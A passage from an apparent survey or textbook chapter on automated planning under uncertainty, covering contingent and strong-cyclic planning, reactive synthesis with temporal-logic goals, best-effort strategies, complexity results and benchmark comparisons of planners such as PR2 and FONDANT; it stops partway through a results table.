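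*Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) plans movements in which contact reduces the uncertainty about a robot's position, much as the walls do for the robot in the dark grid. It covers both conformant plans and plans that react to what the robot feels. The reactive plans can handle more uncertainty.

*Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (2025) looks for plans that reach the goal, stay safe and remain executable however the machine carrying them out behaves. Ordinary conformant planning assumes that each uncertain outcome belongs to one planned action. Here the machine's behaviour can involve several steps that the mission plan doesn't show, and timing also matters.

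*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) uses conformant planning more loosely. Its robot relies on a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets images and text, to judge what it sees. The model's answers can change drastically from one image to the next, so a robot that replanned after every unexpected answer might spend nearly all its time planning. The system instead makes a conformant plan that takes probabilities into account, and replans if an action fails or if new observations no longer fit the belief state on which the plan was based.

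## Plans that branch on what is observed

Most agents can see only part of the state and may have to take an action to see more. Such an agent needs a contingent plan, in which the next action depends on what the agent has observed so far.

### Checking the door

Suppose the porter is on duty, but somebody may have left the door open. Walking from L then leads to D, where the door is shut, or to O, where it is open, and the robot can't see which. As before, it can cross only if the door is open, and it can push or ask the porter only if the door is shut. It can also use a new action, "check", to find out whether the door is open without changing anything.

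| Belief state | Action | Observation | Next belief state |
|---|---|---|---|
| {L} | walk | none | {D, O} |
| {D, O} | check | open | {O} |
| {D, O} | check | shut | {D} |
| {D} | porter | none | {O} |
| {O} | cross | none | {B} |

In this plan, the robot walks to the door and checks it. If the door is shut, the robot asks the porter before crossing. Otherwise it crosses right away. This takes three actions if the door is open and four if it is shut. A robot that could see the door would save one action. A robot that couldn't check would be stuck in {D, O}, because every other action there might be unavailable. So no conformant plan exists.

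In general, let B be the belief state and a an action that the agent can take in every state in B. If the agent then observes o, its next belief state is

γ(B, a, o) = { s′ ∈ γ(B, a) : the agent can observe o in s′ after taking a }.

A strong contingent plan has a bounded number of steps, and each of its branches ends in a belief state that contains only goal states. The plan branches on observations, not on outcomes. For example, a push has two outcomes, but if the robot can't see which one occurred, both belong to the single belief state {D, O}.

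### From WARPLAN-C to Cassandra

David Warren published the first conditional planner, WARPLAN-C, in 1976 as a tool for automatic programming. When it uses an uncertain action, it assumes one outcome and plans from there to the goal, then returns to the action and plans for the other outcome. At the door, it could first plan to cross, then plan for asking the porter before crossing.

A finished plan therefore covers both outcomes of an action, but an action can have only two outcomes. The branches never rejoin, as Pryor and Collins note in *Planning for Contingencies*, so the action "cross" appears twice. After ten two-outcome actions in a row, the plan could have 1,024 branches.

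Researchers largely abandoned this kind of planning until the early 1990s, when several groups adapted partial-order planners to it. A partial-order planner works backward from the goal and orders two steps only when the plan requires it. It records which step supplies each condition that another step needs. If a third step might undo that condition, the planner has to place it before the first step or after the second.

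Peot and Smith's CNLP (1992) can also resolve a conflict between two steps by conditioning, which restricts them to different contingencies so that the agent never carries out both. Labels on each step record the circumstances in which it applies and the goals it serves.

CNLP represents uncertainty partly in its observation actions. Tossing a coin leaves its position unknown, and a separate action for looking at the coin lists three possible results: heads, tails and edge. Tipping over a coin that stands on its edge has only two possible results, so CNLP needs a different action for looking at the coin afterward.

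Pryor and Collins designed their own planner, Cassandra, to separate the uncertain event, the observation and the decision. It works as follows:

1. Plan backward from the goal until the plan relies on one particular outcome of something uncertain. Treat the plan so far as the branch for that outcome.
2. Add a copy of the goal for every other outcome, labelled with that outcome, and plan for each copy.
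3. Exclude from each branch every step that depends on a different outcome.
4. Add a decision step with a rule for choosing each branch. Knowing whether a rule's condition holds becomes a new subgoal.

Cassandra treats finding something out as a subgoal like any other, so it can take several actions. In one example, a driver wants to take Western Avenue, or Ashland if Western is blocked. To find out whether it is blocked, the driver must first travel to a junction on Western, so Cassandra includes that trip in the plan.

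A decision rule tests only what its branch needs. If the goal is for a tossed coin to lie flat, the rules for heads and tails are the same, and the agent can follow either branch. But sometimes a test is needed to stop the agent from following the wrong branch. Suppose kicking a locked door breaks either the lock or the agent's foot. If the lock breaks, the agent opens the door, and otherwise it picks the lock first. Picking the lock requires an intact lock but not a broken foot, so Cassandra adds a test to the second branch that the lock is intact.

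Pryor and Collins believed, but did not prove, that Cassandra's plans always work and that it finds a plan of the kind it can build whenever one exists. Both claims assume that the model lists every source of uncertainty and every possible outcome of each. Finding a plan also requires some way of telling which outcome occurred. The basic version therefore can't solve the bomb task when nobody can tell which package holds the bomb, although dunking both packages would work. An extension lets the plan carry out all its branches, provided that they don't interfere with one another.

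Cassandra was too slow for practical use, and its plans were often needlessly long. For example, its plan for opening a safe and spending the money on an evening out had one branch for each possible combination, and every branch repeated the steps for going to the restaurant and the cinema.

Sometimes no plan can reach the goal in one of the contingencies. In an example from Peot and Smith, snow may block the only road to a ski resort. They suggested letting a planner accept failure in that contingency, so that it can still return a plan for the clear road. The result is a weak plan with the failing contingency marked. Pryor and Collins point out that a planner can't in general recognize when a goal is impossible, so it would have to attach a large penalty to failure instead. It might then accept failure where a solution exists.

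### Sensing in planning graphs

*Extending Graphplan to Handle Uncertainty & Sensing Actions* (Weld, Anderson and Smith, 1998) presents SGP, a planner that builds on Graphplan's layered graphs. Like CGP, SGP keeps a separate graph for each possible world. While the agent can't tell two worlds apart, any action it takes happens in both. Once a sensing action distinguishes them, the plan can include an action in one world but not the other. The robot at the door can then ask the porter only in the world where the door is shut.

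Weld and colleagues report that SGP is relatively fast and avoids the forms of incompleteness found in CNLP and Cassandra. SGP also distinguishes sensing a fact from changing it. If somebody asks a robot whether a door is shut, pushing the door open and then reporting "open" doesn't answer the question. But when an agent needs the information only for its own plan, changing the fact can be better. In the bomb task, an agent that needs to know that the toilet is clear can flush it.

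None of these planners produces loops. WARPLAN-C's branches split and never rejoin, each step of a partial-order plan occurs at most once, and each layer of a planning graph comes after the previous one. Without the porter, Cassandra would plan a push, then another push in case the first failed. Each push would add a new source of uncertainty and another branch in which the door is still shut, so the plan would never be complete.

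### Searching over belief states

A planner can instead search an AND/OR graph whose OR nodes are belief states. Each AND node then has one branch for every possible observation. In outline, the search for a strong plan follows three rules:

1. A belief state is solved if it contains only goal states.
2. It is also solved if some action leads to a solved belief state whatever the agent observes.
3. If a path returns to a belief state that is already on it, abandon the path, because a strong plan never needs to visit the same belief state twice.

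For the robot, {B} is solved from the start. "Cross" solves {O}, and "porter" solves {D}. "Check" then solves {D, O}, because both of its results are solved, and "walk" solves {L}.

A plan that works for one belief state also works for every subset of it, because removing possible states can't make the plan fail. The planner can therefore reuse the plan for those subsets.

MBP stores belief states as BDDs. In *Strong Planning under Partial Observability*, Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues (2006) prove that MBP's algorithm always stops and is correct and complete, a stronger guarantee than Cassandra's. If the algorithm finds no plan, no strong plan exists.

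The order of the search affects its speed and the quality of the plan. An earlier comparison, *Conditional Planning under Partial Observability as Heuristic-Symbolic Search in Belief Space* (Bertoli, Cimatti and Roveri, 2001), found that depth-first search often produced long plans and sometimes lost much time after a bad first choice. The best strategy in the 2006 experiments combined estimates of the distance to the goal with ways of reducing the agent's uncertainty during execution. MBP often outperformed other planners by orders of magnitude.

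Contingent-FF, a 2005 planner, represents belief states the same way Conformant-FF does. It searches with AO\*, so its plans are trees without loops.

Many later planners translate contingent tasks into classical ones, as T0 does for conformant tasks. The translated tasks can be very large and slow to solve. Other planners search belief states directly, and their main difficulty is storing and updating those states compactly.

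Planners also differ in when they plan. An offline planner plans for every possible observation before the agent acts. Its plans are large, but they can guarantee success. An online planner chooses an action, waits for the observation and continues from there. It never has to plan for observations that don't occur, but it may enter a dead end that an offline planner would have found in advance.

Estimating the distance to the goal is harder when the agent has to gather information. From D the robot needs two actions, "porter" and "cross", and from O it needs one. Using the larger number as the estimate for {D, O} gives two, but the robot needs three because it has to check first. The estimate leaves out the check, which looks useless when each state is considered separately. *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2024) proposes estimates that account for sensing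 actions in tasks where outcomes also have probabilities.

### Loops when the agent can't see its progress

Without the porter, the robot can alternate between pushing and checking until the door is open, then cross. Under the fairness assumption it eventually succeeds. It also knows when it has finished, because after "cross" its belief state is {B}.

An agent may also reach its goal without noticing. Suppose the robot's only task is to open the door, and pushing an open door does nothing. If it checks after every push, it learns that it has succeeded one action later. If it checks after every tenth push, it may learn this ten actions later. If it can't check at all, the door eventually opens under fairness, but the robot never knows when to stop. Bertoli, Cimatti and Pistore (2006) therefore define several degrees of solution in *Towards Strong Cyclic Planning under Partial Observability*,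 based on how much delay is acceptable between reaching the goal and detecting it.

Another difficulty appears if the door may be locked and the robot can't tell a locked door from a stiff one. Repeatedly pushing and checking is then not a strong-cyclic plan, because no push will ever open a locked door. It still looks like one in the graph of belief states. The robot starts in {stiff, locked}, and after each push and check it either sees an open door or is back in {stiff, locked}, so a path to the goal always remains. The planner therefore has to track the actual state as well as the belief state, and require a path to the goal from every combination that can occur.

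### When checking is dangerous

A sensing action can have effects of its own. Suppose the robot can check the door only by leaning on it. If the door is shut, nothing happens, but if it is open, the robot falls through and breaks. Leaning always reveals whether the door is open, but it turns {D, O} into either {D} or {X}. Pryor and Collins give a similar example, in which dropping a package would show whether it contains a bomb, but would set off the bomb if there is one.

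A sensing action in a strong plan must meet the same conditions as any other action, however useful the information it provides. In particular, the agent must have a strong plan from every belief state that could result.

Getting to a place where the agent can look can also be dangerous. A driver may use up the fuel needed to drive back before discovering that a mountain road is blocked. An online planner is especially at risk because it may send the driver to look before it has worked out what to do if the road is blocked. Pryor and Collins warn that sensing before a complete plan exists can make the goal unreachable.

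The agent's observations may also go out of date. If the door can swing shut by itself, a robot that checks it and then does something else is back in {D, O}. Cassandra can't represent this, because in its model only the agent's actions change the world. MBP can, if the modeller adds the door's movements to the outcomes of the robot's actions.

Finally, the sensor may be wrong. If "check" can report "open" at a shut door and "shut" at an open one, the robot is still in {D, O} after either report. Repeating the check doesn't help a planner without probabilities, because every report might be wrong, but it can greatly help a planner that uses them. Suppose the door is equally likely to be open or shut, and each report is correct nine times out of ten, independently of the others. After three reports of "open", the probability that the door is open is 729/730, or about 99.9 per cent. This calculation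 no longer holds if the errors share a cause, such as a smear on the camera lens that affects all three reports.

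## Treating nature as an opponent: games and reactive synthesis

If the agent can see every state, one can describe its task as a two-player game. The agent chooses an action, and then the other player, called nature, chooses one of the outcomes that the model lists. Nature stands for whatever determines the outcomes, such as a stiff hinge or another person. Treating nature as an opponent requires the plan to work in every case, but doesn't imply that anybody wants the agent to fail.

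In *FONDANT*, Aminof and colleagues represent nature as a function that selects an outcome for every history ending in an action. A policy, a starting state and one of these functions determine exactly one execution. A policy is strong if the execution reaches the goal for every such function, and weak if it does for at least one.

The agent wins as soon as it reaches a goal state, so this is a reachability game. A strong plan is a winning strategy in this game, and the covered states that the backward method computes are the agent's winning region. From every other state, nature has a winning strategy. Without the porter, for example, nature wins from D by keeping the door shut. It also wins from L, because it can make the robot fall on the stairs as well as keep the door shut.

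### A game with a fair opponent

An opponent that can hold the door shut forever is too powerful if the door is only stiff. D'Ippolito and colleagues therefore give each action three moves:

1. The agent chooses an action.
2. Nature decides which of the two players will choose the outcome.
3. That player chooses it.

The agent wins if it reaches the goal or if nature chooses outcomes itself infinitely often. Nature can therefore win only if it eventually leaves every further choice to the agent, much as the hostile player gave way to the friendly one in the earlier game.

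The same rule keeps nature from winning with the coordinated coins described earlier. Nature could stop the agent from ever getting two heads only by choosing how the coins land infinitely many times, which would make it lose.

D'Ippolito and colleagues prove that the agent has a winning strategy in this game exactly when the original task has a strong-cyclic plan. Otherwise, nature has a winning strategy. The game is a Büchi game, in which a player has to visit certain positions infinitely often. It has about four positions for each combination of a state and an action, so adding fairness in this way doesn't make the task much larger.

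### Reactive synthesis

Computer scientists had studied games of this kind as a way to construct a system automatically from a logical description of what it should do, a problem the logician Alonzo Church posed in 1957. Reactive synthesis is the version of this problem for systems that keep responding to their surroundings, such as a lift controller. Pnueli and Rosner studied it in 1989 for specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single executions and was used earlier to define fairness.

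The specification divides the variables between two players, the environment and the system. In each round, the environment sets its variables, and then the system sets its own. A strategy for the system is a function from the environment's moves so far to the system's next move. The specification is realizable if some strategy satisfies it whatever the environment does, and synthesis means computing such a strategy.

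Suppose the environment controls r, "somebody requests a delivery", and the system controls g, "the robot sets out". The specification "after every request, the robot eventually sets out" is realizable, because the robot can set out in every round. The specification "the robot sets out exactly when there will be a request in the next round" is not realizable, because the environment can always make a request after the robot stays put and make none after it sets out.

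The usual way to solve a synthesis problem is to turn the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the execution step by step and keeps track of what still matters for satisfying the formula. The two players then play on the automaton's states. For infinite executions, the automaton needs a condition on which states occur infinitely often, and this makes the game harder to solve.

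Synthesis is easier for some restricted kinds of formula, such as GR(1), which requires that if certain conditions each hold infinitely often, then certain others do too. Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2019), in *Towards a Unified View of AI Planning and Reactive Synthesis*, report that a method by Maoz and Ringert can handle 54 of 56 common industrial patterns as GR(1), using extra variables.

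### Temporal logic on finite executions

A robot that delivers a sample stops when it has finished, so its execution is finite. LTLf is LTL for finite executions. It has the same operators, but G ("at every moment") covers only the moments up to the last.

A formula can change meaning when executions are finite. GF p means that p holds infinitely often on an infinite execution, but only that p holds at the last moment on a finite one, because no later moment remains in which p could become true. GR(1) goals are therefore of little use on finite executions, since they can express only conditions on the final state. Camacho and colleagues suggest request-response goals instead, of the form G(a → F b), such as "whenever somebody calls the robot, it answers before it stops".

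The ordinary goal of a FOND task says that a condition holds when the execution ends. A temporally extended goal can also concern what happens on the way. Pistore, Bettin and Traverso planned for such goals in 2001. De Giacomo and Rubin (2018), in *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals*, developed methods based on automata for finding both strong and strong-cyclic plans. (LDLf extends LTLf so that it can also describe procedures.)

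### Announcing the door

Suppose people work behind the door, and the robot has to warn them before it comes through. It has a new action, "announce", which sounds a buzzer and is available only when the door is open. The porter is on duty. The goal is

F(in B) ∧ (¬cross W announce).

The operator W is a weak form of "until". The formula means that the robot is in lab B at some moment, and that it either does not cross until it has announced the door or never crosses. The last possibility covers a robot that arrives by the stairs.

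The five original states aren't enough for this goal. In O, the robot should announce the door if it hasn't yet done so and cross if it has, but a memoryless policy gives only one action for O. An automaton supplies the missing memory:

| Automaton state | Meaning | After "announce" | After "cross" | After any other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not yet announced | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | announced | 1 | 1 | 1 |
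| 2 | crossed without announcing | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The automaton doesn't need to record the delivery, because the robot stays in B once it has arrived.

The planner now works with pairs that consist of a state of the robot and a state of the automaton. The start is (L, 0), and the goal pairs are (B, 0) and (B, 1). The pair (B, 2) doesn't count, because the robot has arrived without giving a warning. The backward method for strong plans then works as before. Leaving out pairs that the robot can't reach, it proceeds as follows:

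| Round | Pairs added | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (B, 0) and (B, 1) | none needed |
| 1 | (O, 1) | cross |
| 2 | (O, 0) | announce |
| 3 | (D, 0) | porter |
| 4 | (L, 0) | walk |

The robot walks to the door, asks the porter, announces itself and crosses. To follow this policy, it has to update the automaton as it acts, which here means remembering one fact.

Without the porter, the strong-cyclic method would replace "porter" with "push" in (D, 0). For goals in general, combining the task with an automaton is safe only under stochastic fairness, as the three-room example showed.

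Three automaton states are enough here, but a complicated formula can require an enormous number. De Giacomo and Rubin therefore analyse separately how the difficulty grows with the goal and with the domain.

### Writing a planning task as a synthesis problem

In a synthesis problem, the environment can set its variables to any values, whereas nature in a planning task can choose only among the outcomes listed for each action. After the robot pushes a door, for example, nature may leave the door shut but can't move the robot to another building. To translate a planning task into a synthesis problem, we have to state these limits as an assumption about the environment.

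*Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) outlines such a formula. The environment controls the facts, the agent controls the actions, and the specification has roughly this form:

(initial state ∧ effects) → (preconditions ∧ goal)

If the initial facts match the model and change only as the effects allow, the agent must respect the preconditions and achieve the goal. It must also choose exactly one action at a time. The effect of "push" is that the door is either open or shut at the next moment and everything else stays the same.

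The formula has to state what the agent must still do if nature breaks the rules partway through. In the version that Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith use, the agent must follow its own rules at least until nature breaks one, and it must achieve the goal if nature never breaks any. An earlier translation for GR(1) games got this wrong and classified some realizable specifications as unrealizable. Klein and Pnueli corrected it in 2010.

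*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) notes that fairness can also be part of the assumption. D'Ippolito and colleagues give a formula that requires the goal only in fair executions, but it contains a separate condition for every state, action and outcome. Because the number of states can be huge, they use the game with three moves, which captures fairness without listing these conditions.

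If an agent can make an assumption false, it may be able to satisfy the specification without completing the task. Suppose the synthesizer looks for a strategy that satisfies "if the battery never runs out, the robot delivers the sample". The robot could satisfy this by driving in circles until the battery is flat. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, exclude such cases by accepting an assumption only if the environment has some strategy that keeps it true whatever the agent does. The battery assumption fails this test because the robot can drain the battery.

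### Solving synthesis with a planner

A synthesis problem can also be translated into a planning problem. Each move of the system becomes an action, and each reply of the environment becomes an outcome of that action. The planning state records the latest moves, and the specification becomes the goal. If the environment breaks one of its rules, the model moves to a state that counts as a success for the agent.

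In the delivery example, the system has two actions, "set out" and "stay", and each has two outcomes, "request" and "no request". More generally, if the system has m yes-or-no variables and the environment has n, there are up to 2ᵐ actions, each with up to 2ⁿ outcomes. A planner that handles long lists of outcomes badly will therefore perform poorly on specifications with many environment variables.

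Camacho, Baier and colleagues used this connection in *Finite LTL Synthesis as Planning* to solve LTLf synthesis with planning methods. For infinite executions, *LTL Realizability via Safety and Reachability Games* presents the first complete approach to LTL synthesis that uses automated planning. The approach determines whether a specification is realizable by solving a dual game, in which the players' roles are exchanged. A winning strategy for the environment proves that the system has none. The paper's experiments show that planning can compete with other synthesis methods.

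### When the agent can't force a win

Without the porter, the robot has no winning strategy against an adversarial nature. A standard synthesis program would report that the task is unrealizable and return no strategy. The robot still has to do something, and some ways of acting are clearly worse than others. For example, giving up after ten pushes is worse than continuing to push, because an eleventh push might open the door.

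Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin make this comparison precise. An environment is one of the functions that determine nature's choices. A strategy σ dominates a strategy τ if σ succeeds in every environment where τ succeeds, and strictly dominates τ if it also succeeds in at least one environment where τ fails. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it.

Pushing without limit strictly dominates stopping after ten pushes, so stopping after ten is not best-effort. The pushing and stairs policies are both best-effort, and neither dominates the other. If the stairs are safe and the door is locked, only the stairs policy works. If the stairs are treacherous and the door opens on the third push, only the pushing policy works.

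A winning strategy succeeds in every environment, so it strictly dominates every strategy that isn't winning. If one exists, the best-effort strategies are therefore exactly the winning ones. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) adapts the definition to planning by comparing only strategies that respect the preconditions of actions.

A stronger requirement than best effort is that one strategy should dominate all the others. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) explains that every winning strategy is dominant and every dominant strategy is best-effort. No strategy is dominant while the stairs are open. If they were closed, the pushing policy would be dominant, because it would succeed whenever any strategy could.

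### Why a best-effort strategy always exists

The existence proof classifies histories by what the agent can still achieve. A history is winning if some strategy guarantees success from there, losing if no strategy succeeds from there in any environment, and pending otherwise. A particular strategy is likewise winning, losing or pending after a history if it succeeds in all, none or only some of the environments consistent with that history.

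A strategy is best-effort exactly when, after every history it can produce, it does as well as any strategy could by this measure. The following argument shows why such a strategy σ can't be strictly dominated:

1. Suppose another strategy τ succeeds in an environment where σ fails. The two must act alike up to some history h and then choose different actions.
2. σ can fail after h. Since σ does as well as possible there, no strategy guarantees success after h, so τ fails in some environment too.
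3. τ can succeed after h, so h is not losing. σ therefore succeeds after h in some environment.
4. The two strategies take different actions at h, so nature can respond to each separately. Some environment responds to σ as in step 3 and to τ as in step 2. There σ succeeds and τ fails, so τ doesn't dominate σ.

The agent still needs a strategy that does as well as possible after every history. For a goal that only requires reaching certain states, it can combine two policies. In states where a strong plan exists, it follows a strong policy. In other states from which the goal is still reachable, it follows a weak policy that brings it closer to the goal if the outcomes are favorable. In the remaining states it may do anything, because it can no longer succeed. Once it reaches a state with a strong plan, it switches to the strong policy and is certain to succeed.

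The planner FONDANT returns this policy. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes an earlier method by Faella that combines strategies in the same way for a wider class of goals. Faella's method computes the cooperative strategy assuming the agent will play the winning strategy wherever it can.

For general LTL goals with an assumption about the environment, Aminof and colleagues solve several games on one combined automaton:

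1. Find the positions from which the agent can guarantee the goal under the assumption, and a strategy that does so.
2. Find the positions from which the environment can still keep the assumption, and rule out environment moves that might make this impossible.
3. With these restrictions, find a strategy that reaches the goal if the environment cooperates.
4. Use the strategy from step 1 wherever it wins and the one from step 3 elsewhere.

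In the worst case, this is no harder than ordinary synthesis, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up".

### How much best effort guarantees

*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) points out that if the environment's cooperation makes a goal enforceable, a best-effort strategy will then enforce it. For example, once a lucky push has opened the door, the robot can guarantee success by crossing at normal speed, so a policy that hurries and risks spilling the sample is not best-effort.

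Before that point, the definition requires much less. It doesn't depend on how many environments a strategy succeeds in or how likely they are. A route that needs twenty lucky outcomes can be as acceptable as one that needs only one, provided that neither gives up a guaranteed win.

An additional assumption can settle the choice. If the owner knows that the door isn't locked and will open after enough pushes, the pushing policy wins in every remaining environment. The stairs policy can still fail, so it is no longer best-effort.

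Best effort can also require a dangerous action. Suppose the buzzer is broken, so the robot can't announce the door. The corridor route can then no longer achieve the full goal, because crossing without a warning violates the formula. Only the stairs might still succeed, so every best-effort strategy takes them. Staying in the lab would keep the robot intact but never achieve the goal, and all failures count the same under the definition.

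Adding "the robot never breaks" to the goal doesn't help, because a robot that falls on the stairs already fails the original goal. An owner who would rather have no delivery than a broken robot has to remove "stairs" from the available actions before asking for a best-effort strategy.

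## What the guarantee costs in theory and in practice

Complexity theory sets limits that no planner can beat on the hardest tasks. The results below describe how the time or memory needed to decide whether a plan exists grows with the length of the task's description.

Bylander's *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) established the complexity of classical planning. Littman's *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (1997) did the same for planning with uncertain outcomes and full observation, and Haslum and Jonsson's *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* (1999) did so for conformant planning. Rintanen's *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (2004) added partial observability, the last of the four basic cases. De Giacomo and Rubin's 2018 work on automata, mentioned earlier, covers temporal goals.

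| Kind of plan | Complexity class | What the hardest tasks need | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| classical | PSPACE | polynomial memory; all known algorithms take exponential time | Bylander |
| strong or strong-cyclic | EXPTIME | exponential time | Littman |
| conformant | EXPSPACE | exponential memory | Haslum and Jonsson |
| contingent, with partial observation | 2-EXPTIME | doubly exponential time | Rintanen |
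| strong or strong-cyclic, with an LTLf goal | EXPTIME in the domain, 2-EXPTIME in the goal | exponential time as the domain grows, doubly exponential time as the formula grows | De Giacomo and Rubin |

Each problem is complete for its class, meaning that it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Littman studied plans that only had to succeed with a given probability, but Rintanen points out that Littman's proof of hardness also covers plans that must succeed with certainty.

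Nobody has proved that classical planning needs more than polynomial time, though almost everyone expects it does. Strong planning provably needs exponential time on the hardest tasks, whatever the algorithm.

### Short descriptions of large graphs

Given the complete graph of states and outcomes, the backward methods described earlier can find a strong or strong-cyclic plan in time polynomial in the size of that graph. But the time becomes exponential in the size of the problem description, because n yes-or-no variables can describe 2ⁿ states.

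Rintanen (2016), in *Computational Complexity of Automated Planning and Scheduling*, illustrates this with stacks of blocks. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, and nine blocks have 4,596,553. A problem description that lists every possible move separately grows only with the cube of the number of blocks, and one that uses templates, such as "move block b from s to t", grows in proportion to that number.

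Classical planning is easy when the input is an explicit graph, PSPACE-complete when it is a list of actions and EXPSPACE-complete when it is a set of templates. These classes differ because complexity is measured against the length of the input, which is shorter for more compact descriptions. The worst-case amount of work for a graph of a given size is the same for all three.

Planning can be hard even when the actions are very simple. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹*, note that Bylander's result still holds if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. With one of each, the problem is NP-hard, but they consider it unknown whether it is also in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) lists this case as NP-complete, which would mean it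 is in NP.

### Why uncertain outcomes cost more

Classical planning needs little memory because a program can search for a plan by halving it. To check whether the agent can get from one state to another within 2ᵏ steps, the program tries every state as the halfway point and checks both halves in the same way. It stores only one halfway point for each level of halving, and n levels are enough for n variables because a shortest plan never repeats a state. The search can still take exponential time.

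This method fails when outcomes are uncertain, because halfway through a strong plan the agent may be in any of exponentially many states, and the program can't store them all in polynomial memory.

To show that any method needs exponential time in the worst case, Rintanen uses planning tasks to simulate an alternating Turing machine. An ordinary Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. An alternating one can also branch, and some branching steps need only one continuation to succeed, while others need all of them to succeed. In the planning task, the first kind of step becomes a choice between actions, and the second becomes one action with several outcomes. A strong plan then exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. Alternating machines limited to polynomial memory can solve every problem in EXPTIME, so strong planning is at least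 as hard as any of those problems.

Allowing loops doesn't make the problem easier. Rintanen gives his tasks a counter that makes a plan fail if it takes more than 2ⁿ actions. A loop can't help under this rule, so a strong-cyclic plan exists only if a strong one does. The counter needs only n + 1 extra variables.

Planning for an uncertain starting state is easier than planning for actions with uncertain outcomes if the agent can see everything. When every action has a single result, a program can check the possible starting states one after another, so the problem stays in PSPACE.

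### Why missing observation costs more

With n variables there are 2ⁿ states and 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of states, so five variables already give more than four billion sets. A planner for an agent without sensors may have to search through these sets, called belief states. Haslum and Jonsson prove that a shortest conformant plan never has more steps than there are belief states.

Rintanen's proof for this case uses a planning task that simulates a machine with an exponentially long tape. The tape is far too long to store in the state, so the state records only one cell, and the agent doesn't know which. The plan must specify the whole computation, and it fails if it gets the symbol in the recorded cell wrong. Since any cell could be the recorded one, a plan that works from every possible starting state must get every cell right.

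Finding a contingent plan requires searching over belief states and handling every observation, which together lead to doubly exponential time. If every action has a single result, the complexity falls to EXPSPACE. Each observation then only divides the possible states among the plan's branches, so the branches together never contain more possible states than there were at the start.

Temporal goals enlarge the state space because an automaton has to track progress toward the goal. In the worst case, the number of automaton states is doubly exponential in the length of the goal formula, and it multiplies the number of states in the domain.

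### When the cost is lower

Short plans are much easier to find. If a plan may take only polynomially many steps, the complexity of planning with full observation drops to PSPACE, as Littman shows, and so does that of conformant planning. The same limit lowers the complexity of classical planning to NP. Rintanen considers this one of the main reasons why planning often works in practice, since real plans tend to be short and good heuristics help a program guess them.

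The complexity of conformant planning drops to PSPACE if every action has only one possible result and its effects don't depend on the state, however uncertain the initial state is. Planning is also easier when each fact is always either known or completely independent of the others, because the planner can record each fact as true, false or unknown instead of storing a set of states.

Planning one action at a time doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case. To keep the guarantee, the agent has to know that it will still have a plan whatever the outcome of its first action, so it must still solve the original problem.

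### Certainty can be cheaper than 99 per cent

With full observation, planning for a 99 per cent chance of success and planning for certainty are both EXPTIME-complete. For an agent without sensors, the 99 per cent problem is harder than the certainty problem, because no algorithm can decide it in general. Rintanen attributes this result to Madani, Hanks and Condon and notes that it holds for every required probability strictly between 0 and 1.

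Each added action may raise the chance of success slightly, and there is no general rule for when to stop trying longer plans. A planner that requires certainty only has to track which states are possible. There are finitely many sets of states, so it can eventually establish that no plan exists. Limiting the plan's length makes the probabilistic problem decidable too, and most practical planners impose such a limit.

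### PR2 against four other planners

Worst-case results don't show how a particular planner will perform on a particular task. In the broadest recent comparison, Muise and colleagues ran PR2 and four rivals in 2024 on the 800 tasks described earlier. All five looked for strong-cyclic plans, and each had 60 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per task.

The score is again the sum of the shares of tasks solved in each of the 18 domains. The last column gives these shares as numbers of tasks, rounded to the nearest ten.

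| Planner | Score | Tasks solved, of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| PR2 | 17.75 | 780 |
| PRP | 13.65 | 640 |
| Paladinus | 11.34 | 340 |
| MyND | 10.33 | 360 |
| FOND-SAT | 8.23 | 280 |

Paladinus has a higher score than MyND but solved fewer tasks. One domain contains 190 of the 800 tasks, and MyND solved 84 per cent of those 190 while Paladinus solved 12 per cent. The score gives this domain the same weight as one with eight tasks, so the ranking of these two planners depends on whether one compares scores or the total number of tasks solved.

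PR2 comes first on either count. Muise and colleagues write that it outperforms the other planners in 17 of the 18 domains, but in 14 of those at least one other planner solved the same share of tasks, so PR2 led alone in only three. In the remaining domain, which involves stacking blocks, PRP solved one more task because PR2 ran out of memory.

PR2's main advantage is that it does well in every domain. PRP did very well on the older domains but solved only 9 to 52 per cent of the tasks in each of the four newest. FOND-SAT solved over 90 per cent of the tasks in those four but very few in most of the others. Running PRP and FOND-SAT side by side would have scored at least 16.6, not far below PR2.

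Muise and colleagues remark that researchers often published new planners together with new benchmark domains that showed the planners' strengths over PRP. A planner's lead in the domains its inventors chose is weaker evidence than a lead across all the benchmark domains.

From about half a second onward, PR2 had solved a larger share of the tasks than PRP, but PRP produced smaller policies on the larger tasks.

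### FONDANT against PR2 and FOND-SAT

Aminof and colleagues tested strong planning in 2026 on the 222 tasks in the eight domains that FOND-SAT's inventors had used. Each planner had 30 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory per task. A strong plan exists for 213 of the tasks. FONDANT solved all 213, PR2 solved 204, and FOND-SAT solved 162.

The times in the table are averages in seconds over the 204 tasks that both FONDANT and PR2 solved.

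| Domain | Tasks | FONDANT solved | PR2 solved | FOND-SAT solved | FONDANT time | PR2 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doors | 15 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 0.19 | 52.3 |
| miner | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| elevators | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
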